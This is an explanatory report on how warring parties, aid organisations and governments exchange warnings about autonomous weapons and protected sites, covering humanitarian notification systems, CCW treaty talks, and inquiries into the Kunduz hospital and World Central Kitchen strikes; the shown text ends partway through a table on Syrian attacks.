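# Secure communication between warring parties, aid organisations and governments about autonomous weapons

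## Who would need to talk to whom about autonomous weapons, and about what?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Communication about these weapons takes place between their operators and the people they may hit or alarm: enemy forces, aid organisations, and governments outside the war. It is secure if the receiver can trust where a message came from and an eavesdropper cannot use it for military purposes. The parties to an armed conflict, which lawyers call belligerents, include organised armed groups as well as states. Most of the channels in use today were developed for crewed aircraft, ships and ordinary air strikes, so any lessons they offer for autonomous weapons are inferences.

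A hypothetical case shows what such an exchange has to achieve. State A is at war with State B and sends an armed drone to hunt fuel trucks in a strip of B's territory near the border with neutral State C. Jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone continues on its last instructions, which let it attack anything its software classes as a fuel truck. A's operators know those instructions and that the drone can fly for another fifty minutes, but they no longer know where it is. C's officers can see its position on radar but cannot tell whether A has lost control of it or means to attack them. An aid organisation turned a warehouse in the strip into a clinic nine days ago, and its staff are expecting a water tanker, which looks much like a fuel truck, within half an hour.

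Together, these facts would probably be enough to prevent deaths at the clinic and a clash at the border. C could give A the drone's position, A could send an abort command from an aircraft close enough to get through the jamming, and the clinic could hold the tanker back for an hour. But the duty officers of A and C may have no line to each other, and the only number the clinic has may reach a liaison office where nobody has heard of the drone. Trust is also a problem, because B would gain from faking a call from the clinic if it made A abandon a real attack, and A has good reason not to reveal the position of a drone that B would like to shoot down.

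### The parties and the four uses of a channel

States at war hold the most important facts, especially what a weapon may attack and how long it will keep operating, and they have the strongest reasons to keep them secret. An organised armed group may also operate such weapons, or may control the area around a clinic. Governments that regard the group as terrorists often refuse any contact that looks like recognition.

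The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation based in Geneva, talks to all sides in confidence, and the Geneva Conventions recognise this role. UN agencies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) run many of the clinics, food stores and convoys that need protection, and their staff know which buildings are currently in use. Their standing differs from the ICRC's because a UN agency answers to governments, some of which may be fighting, and a small local NGO may have no contact with a distant air force. Third states, which take no part in the fighting, may be neighbours whose airspace a weapon enters, suppliers who know how the weapon's software behaves, or intermediaries willing to carry messages.

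A channel between these parties has four possible uses. The times in the table are rough estimates because they depend on the weapon and the place.

| Use | Sender | Receiver | Message | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection before a strike | Aid organisation, hospital or UN agency | Every belligerent able to strike the place | Location, function and movements of a protected site or convoy | Days for a building, hours or less for a convoy |
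| Handling an incident | The weapon's operator, or whoever sees the weapon first | The people in danger, the neighbouring state, and the operator if someone else raised the alarm | Where the weapon is, what it may attack, whether anyone can stop it | Minutes |
| Verification of promises | The belligerent that made the promise | The other side, or an inspector whom both accept | Evidence that the weapon kept to agreed areas, targets or hours | Weeks to years |
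| Accountability afterwards | The operator, witnesses and aid organisations | Investigators, courts, victims and their families | Logs, orders and the target data behind a strike | Months to years, if someone saves the records in the first days |

The drone case would require all four. The aid organisation should have passed on the clinic's address nine days earlier, and A and C would have to speak while the drone is still in the air. If A had promised C that it would keep such drones ten kilometres from the border, C would later want proof that the breach was an accident. If the drone hit the tanker, the families of the dead would want to know what A's operators knew and when.

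One communication line could hardly do all of this well. A duty officer with ten minutes left needs a short message he can act on at once. An investigator needs the full log, which A will treat as a military secret. Sharing a clinic's address may protect it from one belligerent but help another find it.

### Who is able to answer a call

Much depends on whether a person still intervenes between the software and the strike. Governments have for years discussed how to define an autonomous weapon under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that is the main forum for such talks. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from a draft that calls these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that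 can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand or if it destroys only objects. A's drone would therefore fall under the definition, even though an officer told it to look for fuel trucks. States changed the draft before adopting a final report in September 2026. In a working paper the month before, the ICRC (2026) had urged them to keep the draft report's definition, which it judged workable and principled.

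An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to strike. One already in use is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, lists targets by importance, and suggests which unit should attack them and with what. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign that began in February 2026, or about 340 a day. Officers supposedly reviewed each target before anyone issued a strike order.

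With a system like Maven, the reviewing officer or the staff who keep the no-strike list (an armed force's own register of objects it may not attack) can remove a target before anyone fires, if a warning reaches them. With an autonomous weapon, nobody reviews the particular target after activation, and the officer who answers the phone may not know what the weapon will hit. Either the warning must reach someone who can recall or disable the weapon, which requires a working link to it, or its contents must already be in the weapon's instructions before launch.

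The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a reviewing officer may have very little time. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned in Klare's article that approval could become a formality if people simply follow the machine. Klare also described the US strike of 28 February on a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary assessment by the US command in the region, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was more likely to be the cause. The need for communication is much the same either way, because the planners' maps lacked a fact that was common knowledge in Minab.

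### Why the law makes information matter

Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, warring parties have duties that depend on what they know and what they could find out, though they are not obliged to maintain a communication channel with aid organisations. The rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

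Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duties of precaution. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and does not have special protection, as hospitals do. They must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The Protocol covers wars between states, and the United States has not ratified it. However, the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law treats the duty to cancel or suspend as binding on every party to any armed conflict,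 including armed groups.

A message can therefore change what the law requires. A's operators may have done all that was feasible to check the area before the clinic called. Once it calls, if they have reason to believe the caller, the building's protected status has become apparent and they must try to stop the attack. This gives belligerents mixed motives, because a good channel helps them obey the law and save ammunition for real targets but also removes the excuse that they did not know.

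With an autonomous weapon, there may be no one who can still carry out the duty to suspend. Under the December 2025 draft, states should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys or disables them. Because of the "and/or", a drone with a self-destruct timer and no working link would satisfy that wording, even though no one could recall it if the clinic called. The limits on time and area would at least let A tell the clinic and C how long the danger will last and where it ends.

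### Where rule-making stands after November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. JURIST reported that they put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is over. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a binding text.

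The group's earlier mandate, from 2023, was to formulate elements of a possible instrument. The group held thirty days of formal meetings on them over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

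Much the same happened in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by a reporter who plainly favours a treaty, describes how the text changed during the closed final sessions. Early in the week, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed part of this account in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate"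 and settled for "elaborate". In a release reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry still called the mandate a significant step forward. That is defensible, since the group may now draft an instrument rather than only its elements, but the mandate does not oblige reluctant states to accept binding rules in 2028.

The main positions going into those two years are as follows.

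- **The United States** holds that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that non-binding rules can keep up better with technology. It had asked for five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument, as Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported, and it argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.
- **Russia** also considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to decide what form the control takes.
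- **The states seeking a treaty** argue that the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting in view. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push, and Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, set out their plan for twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027.
- **The ICRC** wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). After the conference the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

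The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots listed 98 states during the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, while Edwards cited the coalition's figure of 130 supporters. The pro-treaty group is large by either count, but it does not include the United States or Russia.

None of these positions is directly about who should be able to contact whom. The December 2025 draft encouraged states to share how they legally review new weapons, and required each state to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. It did not require states to warn another state or an aid organisation that a weapon had gone astray, and In den Bosch's summary of the final report did not mention such a requirement.

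A channel would not have to wait for a treaty. Diplomats class hotlines and notifications as confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found support for such measures among states that disagree about almost everything else in the CCW talks. Some insisted that the measures must not replace binding rules. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not replace the measures and would need them to function. But states supported the idea only in general terms, and Puscas found no advanced multilateral talks on what measures for AI would look like or who would take part.

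There is no known channel dedicated to communication between belligerents, aid organisations and third states about autonomous weapons. Puscas's study supports this finding for the period up to 2024. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is weaker. The draft text and the reports on the Geneva talks mention no such channel, but a private or little-known arrangement could exist. The partial alternatives leave wide gaps. Humanitarian notification, in which aid organisations give belligerents the locations of their sites and movements, is mainly useful before a strike. A line between the United States and China for AI incidents would connect only those two governments, so the clinic in the hypothetical case could not use it.

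## How do aid organisations tell armed forces where they are?

Humanitarian notification is voluntary. Most formal systems run through the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which collects details of sites and movements and forwards them to a contact point that the armed force has named. Soldiers call this deconfliction, which means exchanging information so that forces do not hit each other or protected people by mistake. Aid organisations increasingly avoid the word because it sounds military and because they want to make clear that they are informing armed forces rather than asking their permission.

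Before 2011, aid organisations mostly shared their locations with armed forces through individual liaison officers, case by case. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (Bebbington, Fang-Horvath et al., 2022) counts at least 13 formal systems in 11 countries since the NATO intervention in Libya that year. OCHA set up ten of them and USAID, the US government's aid agency, three. According to Chatham House, such systems usually appear when the force receiving the notices knows little about conditions on the ground, most often because it is fighting from the air.

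The ICRC and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid organisation, stay outside these systems and deal with belligerents directly, because neither wants an intermediary when it seeks security guarantees. MSF negotiates the terms of its presence, then gives the locations of its facilities to every party operating in the area, including armed groups. It also puts markings on its buildings, which are more useful than GPS coordinates to a group without aircraft.

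### From the form to the acknowledgement

*Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)*, a 2024 explainer by the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), an aid organisation, describes three usual steps. An aid organisation sends the UN the coordinates and a description of the site or movement. The UN passes them to the warring party's contact point. Ideally, the warring party then acknowledges receipt.

Yemen has one of the best-documented notification systems. OCHA set it up in April 2015, about a month after the Saudi-led coalition entered the war, and added an online platform in 2019. OCHA's *Humanitarian Notification System* (2023), a set of training slides from 2022, describes how notices reached the coalition. A UN agency or NGO filled in a form on the platform. An OCHA liaison team in Riyadh reviewed the form, wrote a cover letter and emailed both to the coalition's Evacuation and Humanitarian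 Operations Committee (EHOC), which usually replied in writing within 24 hours. To avoid misunderstandings, one OCHA duty officer at a time handled all contact with EHOC. The duty officer also numbered the notices by hand. The first contact at EHOC was a foreign ministry representative rather than a soldier. Chatham House recommends sending notices directly to the military, but some states have insisted on diplomatic channels.

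OCHA checked that dates and place names matched across the forms and that number plates matched the photographs. It did not check whether a building was what the organisation said it was. OCHA's *Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* (2021), the standing procedure for Yemen, made the sender responsible for the accuracy of the information.

The rules made the process slow. OCHA's *The Humanitarian Notification System* required 48 hours' notice of a movement, or 24 in an emergency. The training slides raised this to 50 and 26 hours to give the liaison team time to process each request. A duty officer was on call around the clock, but EHOC would not acknowledge road movements between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m.

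Permanent sites went on a separate list, which OCHA sent to EHOC every two weeks as a spreadsheet and a map file. New entries usually took effect 48 hours later. Under those rules, the clinic in the hypothetical case, which opened nine days ago, might not have been on a list yet. In the meantime, its staff could have used a temporary notice for the building, which would have taken about two days.

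### What an acknowledgement promises

On the Yemen platform, "acknowledged" meant that EHOC had finished processing a notice and had used that word in its reply. Other possible outcomes were that EHOC returned the notice because it was late or had the wrong coordinates, that EHOC did not respond, or that its computer system was down. Another status covered notices that OCHA had sent but EHOC said it had never received.

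An acknowledgement therefore showed that an office in Riyadh had handled an aid organisation's notice, but not that the information had reached the people choosing targets. Nor was it a promise to spare the site. OCHA's procedure stated that notification created no binding agreement and guaranteed nobody's safety.

In the system for Syria and Iraq, the US-led coalition's confirmation was also meant to include an emergency contact. An aid worker who sees a strike beginning nearby could need that contact more than the confirmation.

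### A convoy notice with numbers

OCHA's *Guidance for Submitting Humanitarian Location Information in Syria and Iraq* (2015) includes a completed form for an imaginary organisation taking shelter materials and medical supplies from Tartus to Salhab in western Syria on 1 December 2014. The times are in UTC, which soldiers call Zulu time, and local time is two hours ahead.

| Point | Latitude, longitude | Reached by road | Time (UTC) |
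|---|---|---|---|
| Office in Tartus | 34.910437, 35.875692 | Start | Leaves 06:00 |
| Petrol station, Baniyas | 35.185033, 35.958037 | M1 | 06:45 |
| Castle, Masyaf | 35.072155, 36.344726 | D35 | 08:00 |
| Office in Salhab | 35.261319, 36.385238 | M50 | 09:00 |

The form also describes the vehicles, a 4x4 and two open trucks, all white with a green logo on the sides. According to the form, about 100 people will gather at the Salhab office, a two-storey building across from a petrol station. Two staff members give their phone numbers and email addresses, and the organisation can choose whether OCHA may pass these to the coalition. Notice had to arrive at least 72 hours before travel, so the deadline was 06:00 on 28 November. The journey home required a separate notice.

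Coordinates need enough decimal places to identify the right building. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so 0.01 degree is about 1.1 km and 0.0001 degree is about 11 m. Rounding the Salhab coordinates to two decimal places would move the point on the map about 460 m, far enough to mark a different building. Rounding them to four places would move it about 4 m.

Mixing up formats causes larger errors. The office's latitude is 35 degrees, 15 minutes and 41 seconds north. If a clerk typed that as 35.1541, the office would appear almost 12 km too far south. The guidance made this mistake easier, because a footnote specified degrees, minutes and seconds while the example used decimal degrees. The Yemen slides also specified degrees, minutes and seconds, but then said that decimal degrees were preferable.

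Time is a larger source of error for a convoy. The guidance asked organisations to report changes on the day if the timings shifted by two hours or the route by more than 1.5 km. If the convoy left Tartus one hour and 59 minutes late and did not report it, it would pass the petrol station in Baniyas at 08:44. According to the form, it should by then be on the last stretch before Salhab, about 38 km away in a straight line. An officer who knew the plan might still recognise three white vehicles with green logos, but a weapon that had only the planned positions and times probably would not.

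It is easier to notify armed forces about a building because it stays in place, but its use can change. If an armed group takes over a warehouse and stores weapons there, the warehouse becomes a military objective, and the aid organisation may not want its name attached to the site. Removing only that warehouse from its list of notified sites would alert the group's enemy, which a neutral organisation must not do. One solution, according to Chatham House, is to update the whole list at regular intervals and give no reasons for removals.

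### When notice turns into permission

A state can decide whether to admit a relief operation, and warring parties can set routes and times for convoys. Once the state has consented, however, an aid organisation does not need new authorisation for each trip. Notification should be complete when the organisation has supplied the date and route.

In many places notification has become a request for approval, because nobody treats a notice as effective until the belligerent has acknowledged it. Chatham House blames some belligerents, which saw a chance to control what aid organisations do, and the UN, which sometimes built notification into its own security rules, so that its staff could not travel without an acknowledgement. Few officials want to drop that requirement, because they might have to answer for it if a convoy later came under attack. Notification was voluntary in Yemen, but according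 to the NRC, a 2022 evaluation found that failure to provide proof of it had in many cases hampered movement.

In Yemen, the procedure for ships and aircraft explicitly required approval. EHOC issued clearances and could give a flight a different time slot. A ship needed permission from a coalition warship before it entered a port on the west coast. Equipment with possible military uses needed clearance before shipping, and clearance could take months. Organisations submitted all these requests on the same platform as their road notices, which probably blurred the difference between giving notice and asking permission.

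### Differences between Syria, Yemen and Gaza

The three best-known systems differed in who received the notices and in what counted as humanitarian. In the table, the information on routes comes from Bebbington and colleagues and from OCHA, and the information on scope comes from Chatham House.

| Place | Route of a notice | What organisations could notify |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Online portal, OCHA, the UN's security department, an Israeli liaison authority | Sites that an aid organisation runs and is confident serve only humanitarian purposes |
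| Syria | OCHA to the US-led coalition, Turkey's foreign ministry, a Russian military centre in Latakia, and the US and Russian governments in Geneva | Aid sites and convoys, camps for displaced people, some schools and bakeries, health facilities, water and power stations |
| Yemen | Online platform, OCHA in Riyadh, EHOC | Aid sites and convoys, development projects, cement factories, World Heritage Sites: more than 28,000 objects |

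Syria's system had a serious gap because the Syrian government never joined. OCHA assumed that Russia passed the notices on to Syrian forces, and Russia withdrew in 2020. Some medical NGOs had refused to take part, fearing that a belligerent would use their coordinates to attack them. In Yemen, OCHA did not notify the Houthis, the armed movement fighting the coalition, partly out of concern that they might abuse information about convoys.

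Yemen's list grew so long partly because each addition seemed harmless. At times it included temporary notices for supermarkets and restaurants that UN staff visited. Senior officials did not want to remove a site and then learn that a strike had hit it. Belligerents also liked long lists, which they could cite as proof of careful targeting whether or not they used them. Chatham House doubts that any armed force can make meaningful use of tens of thousands of notified objects on top of those it has identified itself. It recommends limiting notification to aid organisations' premises and movements, and to other premises under their direct control.

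Gaza's rules came closest to that recommendation, but a short and reliable list is not enough to keep aid workers safe. Gaza was the deadliest place in the world for them in 2025, for the third year running, with 186 killed, according to an OCHA statement in allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026).

### The arrangements in 2026

Much less information is available about current procedures than about those of a few years ago. The Gaza portal described above dates from before the war that began in October 2023, and it is unclear how much of that procedure still operates. OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 26 November put the number of aid workers killed since October 2023 at 600 or more, including 13 since the ceasefire. In October OCHA also noted reported shifts in the "Yellow Line", which marks the area under Israeli military control. If the line moves, a warehouse or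 convoy route may end up on the other side, and an earlier notice may no longer be accurate.

In Ukraine, the system that Bebbington and colleagues described in 2022 covered only movements. Organisations emailed details of a convoy and its cargo at least 48 hours ahead, and a civil-military team informed the relevant units. If soldiers stopped a convoy at a checkpoint, its staff could phone a UN officer, who would raise it with law enforcement. The civil-military team belonged to the Joint Forces Operation, Ukraine's command in the east before the full-scale Russian invasion, so the description may be out of date. Chatham House also lists Ukraine among the countries with a notification system, but it is unclear whether Russia now receives notices, and for which sites. The UN is evidently not relying on notification alone, since in September 2026 it was considering moving aid supplies underground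 to protect them from Russian strikes, according to Reuters' *UN weighs moving Ukraine aid supplies underground after warehouse hits* (2026).

The 2022 survey covered 11 countries but not Sudan, where war began in April 2023. According to OCHA, 71 aid workers were killed in Sudan in 2025, more than anywhere except Gaza. It is unclear whether the country now has a formal notification system.

The 2026 war in Iran differs from the other cases because the government and the Iranian Red Crescent led much of the relief effort. OCHA's *Iran Humanitarian Update Issue No. 01* (2026), which covers the war's first two and a half weeks, describes UN agencies and international NGOs as fully operational but mentions no notification arrangement with the attacking forces. This is only weak evidence that none existed, because aid organisations often don't publicise such arrangements. The 2015 guidance for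 Syria and Iraq, for example, includes a request that users not publicise the system outside the humanitarian community. Even a working arrangement might have left out many state hospitals. In other conflicts, some authorities have refused to let MSF notify armed forces of the medical facilities it supported because they feared that this would make the facilities targets.

### The American prototype

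In 2020 USAID and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, began developing a location-reporting system that might work in any country. CNA, an American research organisation that studies military operations, advised on the project with Stanford University. CNA's paper *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (Lewis, 2022) lists the faults the system was meant to correct. Procedures and forms changed from one war to the next, and aid organisations used incompatible systems. Reports contained errors and duplicates and moved slowly. Senders had little idea who saw their information or how well those people protected it.

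The prototype let each organisation update its own entries in a standard format, choose which armed forces received them and ask for confirmation of receipt. It stored the messages on a blockchain, a shared record in which each new entry includes a code computed from earlier ones, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. This would make it harder for an armed force to deny after a strike that a notice had existed. Lewis also expected the standard format to make it easier for armed forces to add the information to their no-strike lists.

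Lewis proposed using the record to measure how well the channel worked, through measures such as the number of messages sent, the share the armed force confirmed and the average delay. Suppose that aid organisations sent 400 notices in three months and the military confirmed 300 after an average of 20 hours. The two sides could then discuss why a quarter had gone unanswered. If the military counted only 350 arrivals, they would also know that 50 had gone missing on the way. They could not tell from these figures whether a pilot or a weapon ever received the information.

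Potential users were cautious about such a system. Bebbington and colleagues conducted 17 interviews and five focus groups, mostly with aid professionals from richer countries. Participants thought technology could help track messages and check their contents, but stressed that a blockchain would not solve every problem. They wanted regular contact with people in the armed forces and worried that a complicated system would shut out local organisations that could not afford training. Their objections seem reasonable, since better software cannot make a warring party read a notice or act on it. The US government closed USAID in 2025, and it is unclear what has become of the prototype.

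### Sites that are not on the list

International humanitarian law does not mention humanitarian notification. Aid organisations do not have to take part, and a site keeps all its protection even if nobody has told the armed forces where it is. In case of doubt, belligerents must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes has not become a military one. Hospitals lose their special protection only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and even then the attacker must first give a warning.

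Notification changes what an attacker knows about a site, which affects the precautions the attacker can be expected to take. It does not make the site immune, so an attack on a notified warehouse may be lawful if an armed group has filled it with weapons.

Some belligerents have nevertheless treated the list as the limit of their duty. When the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen in 2022, its officials tried to justify the attack by saying that nobody had reported the site through OCHA or the ICRC. Each new entry could strengthen this excuse by suggesting that aid organisations are responsible for identifying whatever an armed force should not hit.

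The NRC advises aid organisations to make sure any agreement with a belligerent says explicitly that notification is voluntary and that protection does not depend on it. It does not conclude that they should give up notification, but it warns against notifying every school, bakery or staff home. It also recommends the term "permanently notified sites" instead of "no-strike list", which suggests that anything not listed is a legitimate target. OCHA used "no-strike list" for years, including in its *No Strike List Guidelines* for Yemen, and the 2022 training slides still used both terms.

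Chatham House likewise wants the legal position made clear from the start, to the media as well as to the belligerents. It also suggests that in some wars where good faith is lacking, it may be better to have no notification system and to keep reminding belligerents of their obligations.

This advice is sound, but a shorter list, though more reliable, leaves out more protected places. It therefore helps only if the armed force keeps looking for those places itself. Written terms can deprive a belligerent of an excuse after a strike, but they cannot make it look for unlisted sites beforehand. The problem could be worse with autonomous weapons. If operators load the notified sites into a weapon as places to avoid, and give it no other way to recognise a clinic, then in practice only the listed clinics are protected, whatever the agreement says.

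## Why have notified hospitals and convoys still been hit?

After an armed force acknowledges a notice, the information still has to reach whoever fires. The liaison office passes it to the staff who keep the no-strike list. Planners should check each operation against that list, and the crew or the weapon needs a copy usable in flight. Once a strike has begun, a plea to stop has to pass through a similar chain within minutes, from the people under fire to a liaison officer, an operations centre, the commander who ordered the attack and the crew.

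Official inquiries into strikes in Afghanistan, Gaza and Syria have traced parts of this path, and none attributed the choice of target to software.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 28 September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan where MSF ran a trauma hospital. The next day MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Defense Department, the US Army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries. According to an internal review by MSF (2015), both American offices confirmed receipt and said they had passed the coordinates on. The hospital had already been on the US no-strike list for eleven months. A US aircraft attacked it on 3 October. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) shows that at least 35 people had received the hospital's location by email before the attack.

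The aircraft's crew did not have the hospital's location. They were flying an AC-130, a gunship that circles its target, and had taken off 69 minutes early to support US special forces, without their usual briefing. At 18:47 their headquarters emailed a file with the location to an officer on board, but it had not arrived when a communications system on the aircraft failed at 21:09. Nobody at headquarters checked whether the officer had received it. The time stamp on the officer's computer showed that the email arrived on the afternoon of 4 October. The planners had not used the no-strike list either, because the procedure for approving operations did not require it.

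The intended target was a compound, about 400 metres from the hospital, that Afghan special forces planned to clear that night. The American ground commander could not see the compound and relied on an Afghan description. He sent the aircrew the right coordinates, but they had just evaded a threat from the ground, and from their new position their sensors showed an empty field. They searched for the nearest large compound and found the hospital.

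Later, from directly overhead, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again and saw the correct compound. The operator wanted to be "100% sure" before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator asked the ground force for a better description but did not mention that the coordinates now pointed to a different building. The reply described an arched gate on the north side, which matched the hospital, so the crew trusted the description over the coordinates.

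The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw nothing hostile. The ground commander ordered the strike because he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near the target, although the convoy was still about nine kilometres away. One minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were actually aiming at. Nobody there acknowledged the message or plotted the position.

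The table combines MSF's phone log with the American record. Times are local.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire | US |
| 02:19 | MSF in Kabul phones the US-led military mission | Both |
| 02:20 | MSF phones the ICRC | MSF |
| 02:32 | MSF phones OCHA's military liaison in Afghanistan and the Defense Department in Washington | MSF |
| 02:33 | The officer who took the first call tells a US operations centre that the aircraft is hitting the hospital | US |
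| 02:37 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital | US |
| 02:38 | The ground force radios the crew to cease fire | US |
| 02:45 | OCHA texts that it has passed the message on through "several channels" | MSF |
| 02:50 | MSF reaches the Afghan interior ministry, which promises to contact ground forces | MSF |
| 02:52 | MSF's military contact texts that he still does not know what happened | Both |
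| 02:56 | MSF texts him again, insisting that the strikes stop | MSF |
| 02:59 | He replies: "I'll do my best, praying for you all" | MSF |
| 03:09 | OCHA asks whether the strikes have stopped | MSF |
| 03:13 | MSF answers that they have | MSF |

The first call got through 11 minutes into the attack, and the order to stop came 19 minutes later. The operations centre thought the gunship was firing at a different building, so its staff asked the crew about their target instead of telling them to pause. According to the radio transcript, the caller wanted to confirm that the trauma centre "to the south" was unharmed, and the crew answered that all their fire was on the T-shaped building. That building was the hospital. The officer then phoned MSF back to check the coordinates. The order went by phone to the ground commander and by radio to the crew. A rule to pause first and ask questions later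 could have saved most of those 19 minutes.

If the American times are right, nobody told MSF that the firing had stopped. MSF's review estimated that the strikes lasted about an hour, and some staff said they ended as late as 03:15. The American figure of 30 minutes comes from the aircraft's recordings, which should be more reliable about when that aircraft fired, but the discrepancy remains unexplained. The US inquiry counted at least 30 dead, and MSF (2016) later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

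The US military attributed the strike to a combination of human error, faulty procedures and broken equipment. CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, said that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital, and took administrative action against the service members concerned. Two days before the strike, a US official had asked MSF whether Taliban fighters were "holed up" in its facilities, and intelligence reports confirmed that wounded Taliban were being treated there. The generals found no report confirming that fighters used the hospital as a base. The recorded conversations support the explanation of error, but the US military was judging its own conduct.

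CENTCOM announced that aircraft would carry the no-strike database from take-off and that MSF would have a direct line to the US command centre in Afghanistan. These changes address the lost email and the slow relay of calls. They would help a crew looking at the wrong building only if the crew checked the building's position against the database.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, in Gaza. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed Israel's response in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). He could not compel anyone to give evidence, but he spoke to senior Israeli officers and watched the unedited drone video, without sound.

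The charity had sent an Israeli liaison office details of the vehicles, route and staff, with photographs. The office translated the approved plan and forwarded it to Southern Command, the headquarters for Gaza. The main order there dealt mostly with the jetty where the food arrived, and the convoy's movements were in an annex that went out separately some hours later. Israeli military investigators said these details never reached the drone operator or the brigade watching the convoy.

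The plan also did not mention armed guards. A locally hired guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, and brigade officers concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. They asked the liaison office about the gunmen. The office could not reach the convoy, so it tried other contacts and eventually reached the charity's headquarters in the United States. Headquarters sent WhatsApp messages to a worker who had gone ahead to the warehouse, and the worker replied that the guards had "fake guns". This exchange apparently continued after the vehicles had been hit.

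At the warehouse, a higher headquarters refused the brigade permission to strike because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks. The division commander also ordered an end to strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When three of the charity's vehicles drove away, brigade staff decided the situation had changed and they could now attack. A drone operator had mistakenly thought someone put a gun into one of them, but the guards were in another vehicle, heading north.

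The charity's logos were on the vehicles' roofs, but the operators could not see them in the dark. The drones hit the three vehicles within four minutes, while survivors of each strike fled to the next vehicle. The first strike probably killed one person and the other two strikes six. The brigade did not repeat the identification its rules required before the second and third strikes. Israeli personnel told Binskin that it took about an hour to discover the mistake, through social media.

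Israel called the attack a grave mistake caused by misidentification and breaches of procedure. It dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three of higher rank. World Central Kitchen called the strike a direct attack and demanded an independent investigation. Binskin concluded that the Israeli military had not knowingly targeted the charity, and that direct communication with its staff on the ground would probably have cleared up the confusion. He left it to Israel's military prosecutor to consider a British media report that a senior brigade officer involved had signed a letter calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza.

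### Listed sites in Syria

The Syrian cases are harder to explain as accidents. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General set up a Board of Inquiry to examine seven attacks in the north-west on sites that the UN supported or had on its notification list. The Board's report was 185 pages long, according to UN News (2020), and the Secretary-General sent a summary of it to the Security Council. *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, by Hamza, presents extracts from it for teaching, which cover four sites and who received their coordinates.

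| Site | OCHA sent the coordinates to | Date of attack | Board's view of who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
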